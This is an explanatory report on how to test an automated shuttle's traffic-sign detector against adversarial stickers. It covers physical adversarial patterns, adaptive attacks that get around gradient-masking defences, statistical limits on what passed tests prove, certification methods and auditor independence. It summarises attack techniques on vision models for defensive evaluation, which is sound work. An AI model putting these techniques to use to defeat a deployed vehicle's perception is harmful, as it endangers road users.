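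The team 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. They had included the printer's colour errors in the simulated conditions. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in only two. It labelled a baseball with a similar pattern an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100. The classifier had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time.

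Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration. The tester should take the range of conditions from the shuttle's operational design domain, such as the distances, lanes and lighting in which the shuttle has to read the sign. If the range is too narrow, the pattern will fail on the street and the shuttle will look safer than it is. If it is too wide, the search may find nothing within the agreed limits and miss a pattern that is dangerous even though it works only in daylight.

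### Why the search must adapt to the defence

When a search finds nothing, either the detector is robust or the search is faulty. Researchers have repeatedly mistaken the second for the first.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors all claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the underlying weakness, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model sees the picture. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow, although larger changes can still fool the model.

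To get around such a step, Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the full defence but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many repetitions. Against defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them. Adversarial training, as developed by Mądry and colleagues, did not mask gradients and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

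Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a classifier so confident that the computer rounded nearly all of the gradient to zero. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measure of robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same problem in models that read voting ballots and traces it to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A tester therefore has to check for masking even if the developer has added no defence.

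By 2020 nearly all inventors of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made the tests reliable. They chose 13 defences from leading conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no defence. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences. The inventors of 12 of them accepted that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the thirteenth did not reply.

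The inventors of the defences mostly had the right tools, but they commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its source code to find the part the defence depended on, then attacked that part as simply as possible. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

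That conclusion now looks too strong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents tried to break published defences. The agents solved up to 75% of simplified exercises, but at most 21% of tasks that used researchers' real code. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the second figure is probably higher today. A tester could reasonably use such agents to propose attacks, but shouldn't pass a system just because the agents failed to break it.

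### Evaluation rules and AutoAttack

The broken defences led to better rules. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of a faulty search:

- An attack without access to the model does better than one with access.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger alterations does not raise the success rate, or unlimited alterations do not bring it to 100%.

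If the search for adversarial inputs works, giving the attacker more knowledge, time or freedom should never make the attack less successful. Researchers still rely on checks for this. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD, which uses the model's gradient, with an attack that needs no gradient. The gradient-free attack was weaker on nearly every type of model, as expected, but the comparison exposed gradient masking in one type.

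Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons into a checklist. It asks researchers to report accuracy on unaltered inputs, use several different kinds of attack, plot attack success against the size of the alteration, and confirm that their adaptive attack beats the standard ones. Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee effort. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers every item, and the attacks it lists as adaptive include one designed for the model and a general-purpose one that predates the defence.

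Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is another gradient-based method, and one uses no gradient at all. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Using several attacks can reveal more failures than using one, since two attacks that each fool a model on 30% of pictures could together fool it on up to 60%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

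Fixed settings make results comparable and prevent a developer from choosing settings that weaken the attack. But AutoAttack then does not adapt to the defence, so a new defence might defeat it without being robust. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. For the shuttle, the tester could first run a version adapted to detectors, then design an attack on whatever defence the developer has added.

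### Where the benchmark stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the field's reference benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its models. The largest category uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most robust model in this category correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The category's newest models date from 2024.

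Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 99.5% of them, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of this difference comes from the choice of network. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, robust models average 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack, even though the attacker may change each pixel only half as much. A shuttle meets many more ordinary signs than altered ones, so a test report should always include accuracy on unaltered pictures as well as accuracy under attack.

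Perfect scores may be impossible on this benchmark. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fool people. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that the ranked models differ in size, training budget and use of artificial training pictures, so a higher rank does not prove that a training method is better. All the models in Bunzel's analysis classify single photographs, whereas the shuttle has to find a sign in a moving street scene. The leaderboard can help a developer choose a training method, but a city can't use it to determine whether a shuttle is robust.

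### From the model to the whole shuttle

After the search, the tester must check whether the detector's error makes the vehicle miss a stop. No single test setting is enough, because settings that allow many attempts leave out much of the vehicle, and realistic ones allow few attempts.

| Setting | What it adds | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Fast, repeatable search over thousands of patterns | Leaves out tracking, planning and braking |
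| Recorded drives | Real streets, real camera noise and many frames in a row | The recording cannot change if the shuttle would have braked |
| Closed-loop simulation | The shuttle's decisions change what it sees next, and crashes harm nobody | The results depend on how realistic the simulator is |
| Hardware bench | The real camera or computer, with its actual timing and image processing | Special equipment, and the scene is still artificial |
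| Closed track | The real vehicle, printed pattern, light and brakes | Few runs, and only the road layouts that the track has |

Testing a model alone takes little computing time. Talluri measured between 18 and 90 minutes for AutoAttack on one graphics processor, depending on the model. On a track, every attempt requires a drive, so the tester tries only the most promising patterns there. The track also limits what can be tested. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes a trial of an automated shuttle in a French project on approving AI-based transport. The trial left out roundabouts and merging ramps because the test track had none. The paper calls for an approval plan to divide the checks among audits, simulation, controlled tests and open roads, and to justify anything it excludes.

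Simulation fills many of these gaps, but its results should count only if the tester can show that they match reality. Régnier and colleagues draw on the framework for assessing the credibility of simulations in the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems. A simulator that predicts braking distances well may still be unsuitable for adversarial tests, which depend on printed colours, glare, fine texture and the camera's response to them.

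The most direct check is to test the same patterns in the simulator and on the track, and compare how often the shuttle detects the sign at each distance. An overall average isn't enough, because the simulator could overstate the attack's effect at 40 metres and understate it at 10. The average could then be right while the prediction about stopping is wrong.

A simulator can overestimate or underestimate how well a pattern works. The camouflage film for vehicles described earlier worked better in simulation than on a scale model. Overestimates like this cause false alarms, which a track test can correct. Underestimates are more dangerous, because the tester will never print a pattern that looks weak in simulation. The comparison between simulated and physical results should therefore include some patterns that the simulator predicts will fail. The tester should also repeat the comparison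 after a change of camera or image processing.

### Scoring the result

Testers have to state what counts as a failure when they report a score. Suppose the shuttle stops on all 20 approaches to an unaltered sign, but on only 14 of 20 when the sign carries the best pattern. The attack success rate for the whole vehicle is 30%. In the same runs, the detector might have missed the sign in 85% of video frames. The whole-vehicle rate is the one that matters for deciding whether to run the shuttle, but the detector's miss rate helps the developer see how much the shuttle relies on tracking and maps to compensate for a weak detector.

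The report should also give the result for each pattern, the number of attempts, and the patterns that failed. There is little agreement on how much testing is enough. *Testing and certification of automated vehicles* (Baldini, 2020), a report for the European Commission, recommended common metrics for how thoroughly a test covers an AI system. Without them, two competent testers could examine the same shuttle and reach different conclusions.

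### Current tools and measurement work

Some newer tools are designed to detect faulty tests automatically. Auto-ART, the open-source program that Talluri describes, contains more than 50 attacks and checks for signs of gradient masking before it runs the ones that need the most computation. It detected masking in 11 of 12 known cases (92%). The rate on new cases is probably lower, because Talluri chose the detection threshold to reach 92% on those same 12 cases. One of the program's three warning signals is an unusually large gradient, which would not flag the overconfident classifier described above, because its gradient was near zero.

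Talluri's second result matters more for the shuttle. Most robust models are trained against faint changes spread over the whole picture. Auto-ART also tried other kinds of alteration, including attacks that limit the total change but can change a few pixels a lot, much as a sticker does. On ten CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under the worst kind of attack was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under the usual kind. The gap depends on how large an alteration of each kind the tester allows, and Talluri tested no driving systems. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a leaderboard score as evidence that a model can withstand stickers.

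NIST has a programme on perception in automated driving. Its 2023 presentation, *Robust AI for ADS*, sets out plans to develop measurements for object detectors, starting with open-source models and public data. NIST was also acquiring an automated test vehicle and planned to work with a Virginia research institute that has its own test road. The presentation contains no robustness results.

The programme focuses on uncertainty estimation, in which a detector also estimates how likely its output is to be correct, so that the vehicle can slow down when confidence is low. NIST prefers this to relying on adversarial training alone, because developers can't know every dangerous road condition in advance. It could help with vandalised signs that were not in the training data. It is less certain to work against a deliberate attack, since an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that makes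 the detector produce a wrong output with high confidence. A useful measurement would therefore have to include attacks on the uncertainty estimate. Computing time is also a problem, because one of the methods NIST describes combines about 200 neural networks, and a moving vehicle has very little time to run them.

### What white-box access adds

White-box access lets the tester find more failures with the same effort. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate under white-box attack and 64% accurate when the attacker had no direct access to it. A black-box tester would therefore have found errors on 36% of pictures instead of 54%, a third fewer.

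The difference in effort can be even larger. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run, while its black-box attack makes up to 5,000 queries for each picture. That is feasible on a computer, but driving a shuttle past a sign 5,000 times to improve one sticker is impractical. A tester who has only the finished vehicle will usually have to develop patterns on a substitute model, and Wang and colleagues found that such patterns often don't transfer to production cars.

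Partial access is also useful. A developer might let the tester see the detector's confidence scores, query it without limit on a computer, or examine its training data. Source code is especially valuable if the developer has added a defence; Tramèr and colleagues, for example, relied on it to work out where each defence might fail. With full access, the tester can also run both kinds of attack and compare them, which is one of the best checks for gradient masking.

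According to Carlini and colleagues, a model that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks under the same limits, but the reverse is not true. If the tester reports results for both kinds of attack, the city can see how much of the shuttle's apparent robustness depends on keeping the model secret.

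## What does a passed test prove?

If a tester puts a sticker on a stop sign and the city's shuttle then drives past without stopping, the tester has proved that the shuttle has a weakness. Anyone who doubts it can repeat the drive. If the tester tries hundreds of stickers and the shuttle stops every time, the result proves only that this search, with this budget, found no sticker that works. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes the same point about models trained to resist attacks, where usually the most anyone can conclude is that a specific attack failed.

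Statistical analysis of many passes can put an upper limit on the failure rate, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that no failure exists within stated bounds. Both methods show more than a single pass does, but less than people tend to assume.

### What many passes are worth

Suppose the shuttle fails on a share *q* of its approaches to a stop sign, and that the approaches are independent. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any *q* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. This leaves

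$$(1-q)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes.

Small tests establish very little by this measure. Twenty passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. In the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, most stickers failed in all three runs. But a sticker that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of 20.

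A single failure raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developer fixes the fault, the test count has to restart from zero, because the earlier passes came from a different system.

The trials also have to be independent. If the tester drives past the same sign 300 times on one sunny afternoon, and the outcome depends mainly on the light, the 300 passes may provide little more evidence than one. The tester should spread the trials over different signs, days and weather.

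Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the limits that railway engineers use. At the highest safety level, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 million hours without such a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of running one train continuously. The paper contrasts such targets with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is enormous, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because one is an error rate per picture and the other is a failure rate per hour.

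### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Even 30,000 independent passes put an upper bound on the failure rate only for approaches like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

A system's failure rate can depend heavily on which situations are tested. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined neural networks that researchers had built for an early version. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with another aircraft. When both aircraft flew at the same height, each batch contained an average of 17 near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07.

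In the second case, at least 93 of every 100 batches would contain no near-collision. A tester who ran one of those batches could correctly report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below two in a million.

Bak and Tran then searched backwards from the positions in which the aircraft are too close, calculating which earlier positions could have led there. This usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and it found kinds of failure that random testing had missed. In 150 million random encounters between aircraft at different heights, every near-collision involved a protected aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. In another case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

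Both results are correct. Random testing is a good guide to ordinary traffic, where such encounters are extremely rare, but someone who deliberately flies at the aircraft can choose the speed and angle that cause one.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 63%.

A tester could extend the statistics to attackers only with a random sample of everyone who might attack the shuttle, which nobody can draw. If 20 teams sampled this way all failed, then probably no more than 14% of such teams would succeed. Even then, the sample would not include attackers with tools that do not exist yet.

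### HAWK and the limits of expert review

Cryptography has a recent example of such a tool. In 2022 NIST asked for new digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message. The schemes had to remain secure against quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a serious attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

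The attack reduces the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than their designers had thought. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped the model organise its work. One of the model's several agents dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another got it to work, so even within this project, one failed attempt was poor evidence that the idea could not succeed.

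HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standardisation process. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Some Notes about Anthropic's New Results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

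A vehicle test report should include near misses, because a slightly better attacker might succeed. If the best sticker lowers the detector's confidence in a stop sign from 95% to 55%, and the shuttle ignores anything below 50%, the shuttle has passed by only five percentage points.

HAWK was no weaker in July 2026 than it had been two years earlier, but the methods of attacking it had improved. The same can happen to a sign detector after it passes a test, so the test report should state how much computing time and expertise went into the search for weaknesses. Attacks on cryptography also continue after approval. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes later work by Anthropic that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards already adopted, without putting today's data at risk.

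Vehicle perception systems get less outside scrutiny than cryptographic designs. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite the whole field to attack them, whereas a vehicle manufacturer keeps its models secret and may show them to one tester for a few weeks. Passing two years of public attack is much better evidence than passing a few weeks of private testing.

Cryptographers have good reason to expect a mature scheme to withstand attack, whereas researchers with full access to an image model can usually break it, often by adapting the attack to its defence. When a search finds no weakness, a faulty search is therefore a more likely explanation for a sign detector than for a signature scheme. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would also restore its intended security, though it would lose its efficiency advantage, while a sign detector has no comparable setting to change.

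Vehicles are harder to attack than signature schemes in one respect. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme in use can forge messages from anywhere, but an attacker using a sticker has to put it on a particular sign and fool the rest of the vehicle's systems as well as the detector.

### Proofs about small networks

A robustness certificate covers every alteration within a stated limit, including those no tester has thought of. For small networks, a computer can sometimes determine exactly whether the network is robust to all of them.

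Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did so for the ACAS Xu networks. Developers had considered replacing an advice table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the units at zero are known, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the rule while temporarily letting some units give impossible values, then repairs those values one at a time. It considers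 a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, including one that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Six rules held on every network to which they applied. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the program timed out on four others. It also timed out on an eighth rule. The last two rules failed. The researchers judged one failure acceptable, but the other revealed a real inconsistency with the original table.

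They also checked for adversarial inputs. Around one example, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input (on the networks' own scale) would alter the advice, and they found a change of at most 0.05 that did. Ordinary testing could not have proved the first result, because failing to find such a change does not show that none exists.

However, proving that a network behaves correctly does not prove that the aircraft following its advice is safe. In one of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found, the networks sensibly advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, but their own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A proof that the whole system is safe must also model how the aircraft moves and how the advice changes from second to second.

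Bak and Tran managed this under narrower conditions. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that a version of the system that rounds its inputs avoids every near-collision. The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows the system's advice immediately, and that the other aircraft flies straight. At speeds just below that range, they found a case where the original system fails to prevent a near-collision. A developer could use such a result to set the operational design domain.

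Doing the same for a camera is much harder. Katz and colleagues prove that checking such rules is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. One proof about a 300-unit network took 50 hours. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units by 2019.

The other problem is deciding what to prove, and faster computers would not solve it. An engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" with a few numbers, but nobody can write a formula for every possible photograph of a stop sign. Proofs about image models therefore usually show only that the label stays the same for all pictures sufficiently similar to a given one.

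### When the software differs from the proof

A mathematical proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but the computer in a vehicle rounds them. For example, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> comes out as 0 in single precision, a common number format, and as 1 in double precision. Changing the order of additions can also change the result, and the order may vary when a processor does many calculations at once.

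In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic. It monitors the errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on a computer with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested could be fooled, even those that handle their own rounding errors properly, because the verifiers checked the ideal network rather than the one that would actually run. An honest developer would not build such a network, so for most products the danger is a small discrepancy between the two rather than deliberately hidden behaviour,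 but a tester who suspects tampering can't rely on the proof.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers. A certificate should therefore name the exact software and hardware it applies to, and the tester should attack the deployed version as well. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, which has predictable rounding errors, might allow reliable proofs about deployed networks.

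### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger image models. The system makes many copies of a camera image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

The 3/*n* limit fails against an attacker because the attacker chooses the inputs. Smoothing adds random noise after the attacker has chosen them. If the noise is much larger than the alteration, the noisy copies of the altered picture are almost the same as those of the original, so the most common label is hard to change.

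Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how much protection this gives. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An alteration δ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, this reduces the label's probability from *p* to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

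Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. The size of the alteration, ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With two possible labels, the most common one stays ahead as long as its probability is above one half. This is true of every alteration smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

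The formula also works with more than two labels if *p* is above one half, because it treats all the others as one label. No larger radius can be certified from *p* and σ alone.

If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If the attacker spreads the alteration evenly, each value can change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale and which nobody would notice.

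A sticker might cover 1,000 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and change all three colours of each by half the brightness range. The size of that change is √(3,000 × 0.5²), or about 27. This is more than 23 times the certified radius, so the certificate, though valid, doesn't show whether the sticker works.

More noise would increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label on 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The model used for a radius of 3.0 classified only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly. Newer networks would probably do better, but a radius of 27 is nine times the largest of these.

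The tester has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Certifying each ImageNet picture took them 110 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies. Labelling a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels about two metres. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so a vehicle that runs the original network without the noise has no certificate.

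### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels differently, but does not establish that the label is right. If an attacker's sticker has already made the model label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the system may certify "speed limit", and the certificate will be correct because no small further change would alter the label. A model that labelled every picture "stop sign" could also have certificates for all of them.

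They add that a certificate for one kind of alteration may not cover others. For example, turning a sign slightly changes many pixels, so the change may fall far outside the certified limit even though it looks harmless. Many certificates also cover such a small range of changes that larger ones can still be invisible to people. An attacker who can read the certificates also learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other precautions, and warn of "security theater".

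They accept the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh it. Whether it does depends on who reads the certificate and how well the limits are explained, and they give no measurements of how users respond.

A better reply to their main point, at least for tests before deployment, is that the tester has the true label of each sign, which a vehicle on the road lacks. The tester can therefore count only the pictures for which the system's label is both correct and certified, and no attack within the limit can cause an error on those. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that certificates guarantee this when the true label is known.

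Certificates and statistics can make up for each other's weaknesses. If the tester draws 300 pictures at random from the shuttle's normal operation, and all 300 are correct and certified, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of similar pictures would be incorrect or uncertified. This result holds whichever change an attacker chooses within the certificate's limit, because the certificate covers them all. The tester still has to make the limit fit the attacks that matter.

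### Certificates for stickers

Some certificates assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the picture, but can change it in any way, which describes a sticker much better. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, a defence that provides this kind of certificate by covering parts of the picture.

The system uses a set of masks, at least one of which will completely hide a sticker of the stated size wherever it is placed. It first classifies the picture with each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, they must be correct, provided the model can read the sign with the sticker hidden. If some disagree, the system adds a second mask to each masked picture whose label is in the minority. A wrong label will change when the second mask hides the sticker, so the system rejects it. A correct label obtained with the sticker already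 hidden stays the same wherever the second mask goes. The system can therefore certify a picture if the model labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks.

On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. That patch is about the size of the sticker that far exceeded what smoothing could certify.

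The original method worked much less well on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), it certified only 1.7% of German sign pictures with one network and 4.8% with another, for a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The networks had not learned to recognize partly covered signs. Training them on masked pictures raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

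When the same study attacked the improved systems with real adversarial patches, the systems labelled 80.9% and 85.7% of the pictures correctly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that an attack gives an upper limit on true robustness and a certificate gives a lower one. The first network would therefore label between 53.5% and 80.9% of the pictures correctly against the best possible patch. The upper figure is probably too high, because the attack targeted the network without its defence. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares several related defences and finds a wider gap between certified and actual success on traffic signs than on ImageNet, so certificates may understate how well a defence for a sign reader works.

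The traffic-sign study used only digital patches, which limits what its attack results show about real stickers. This matters less for the certificates, since they cover any colours within the patch, including those a camera would record from a printed sticker. Patch size is a more serious limit, because the certificates cover a patch of 2.4% of a picture cropped around the sign, while the shuttle's threat model allowed stickers on up to a fifth of the sign itself. The certificates also assume a single patch, whereas the original stop-sign attack used several separate stickers. They apply to a classifier that receives one cropped picture, and don't protect against fake signs.

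Patch certificates are still a good answer to the complaint that certificates cover the wrong attacks. But much work is left, since even the better of the two networks had no guarantee of the right label on 40% of the pictures.

### What a test report can support

The table applies these limits to typical results. Each result holds only for the version of the system that the tester examined.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
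|---|---|---|
| With one sticker, the shuttle misses the stop sign on 6 of 20 approaches | The shuttle is vulnerable to this sticker in the conditions tested | 30% of stickers would work |
| An adaptive search with full access finds no working sticker | This search, with its stated limits and budget, found none | No working sticker exists |
| The shuttle passes 300 independent, randomly chosen approaches | With 95% confidence, it fails on at most about 1% of similar approaches | An attacker has at most a 1% chance of success |
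| Exact verification proves a rule about a network | No input in the stated range breaks the rule, if the deployed software matches the proof | The whole vehicle or aircraft is safe |
| Smoothing certifies a picture's label at a radius of 1.16 | Apart from a small stated chance of error, no smaller alteration changes the smoothed system's label | The label is correct, or a sticker cannot change it |
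| A sign reader has patch certificates for 60% of test pictures, all with correct labels | On those pictures, no single patch of the stated size causes an error | The system resists larger stickers, several stickers or fake signs |

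## What makes a tester independent and competent?

A report that no sticker fooled the shuttle is only as reliable as the tester's search for one that would. The city therefore needs a tester who is skilled enough to find weaknesses and has no reason to overlook them.

A firm can count as a third party even if the developer hires it, pays it and can replace it next year. An agency can learn more by asking five questions about the arrangement than by checking whether the firm is a third party.

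| Question | What the agency can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | The contract or letter of assignment | The developer can switch to a more lenient firm |
| Who pays? | The fee, payment dates and conditions | The developer can hold back payment |
| Who sets the scope? | Who wrote the threat model and who can change it | The developer can strike out an attack it dislikes |
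| Who may publish? | The confidentiality clauses | The developer can veto the release of results |
| What does the tester lose by failing the client? | The share of its income that comes from this developer, and what else it sells to the same developer | The developer is its largest client or its employer |

### Evidence from pollution audits

The best evidence that such arrangements affect honesty comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Existing rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants reported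 paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
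- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The change in reports therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

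The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not statistically significant for air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had less reason to change.

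Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The readings in audit reports jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment.

A simple calculation shows why the parts reinforce each other. Suppose a false pass earns the tester future business worth *V*, a back-check exposes it with probability *c*, and exposure costs the tester *F*. Honesty then pays if

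$$cF > V$$

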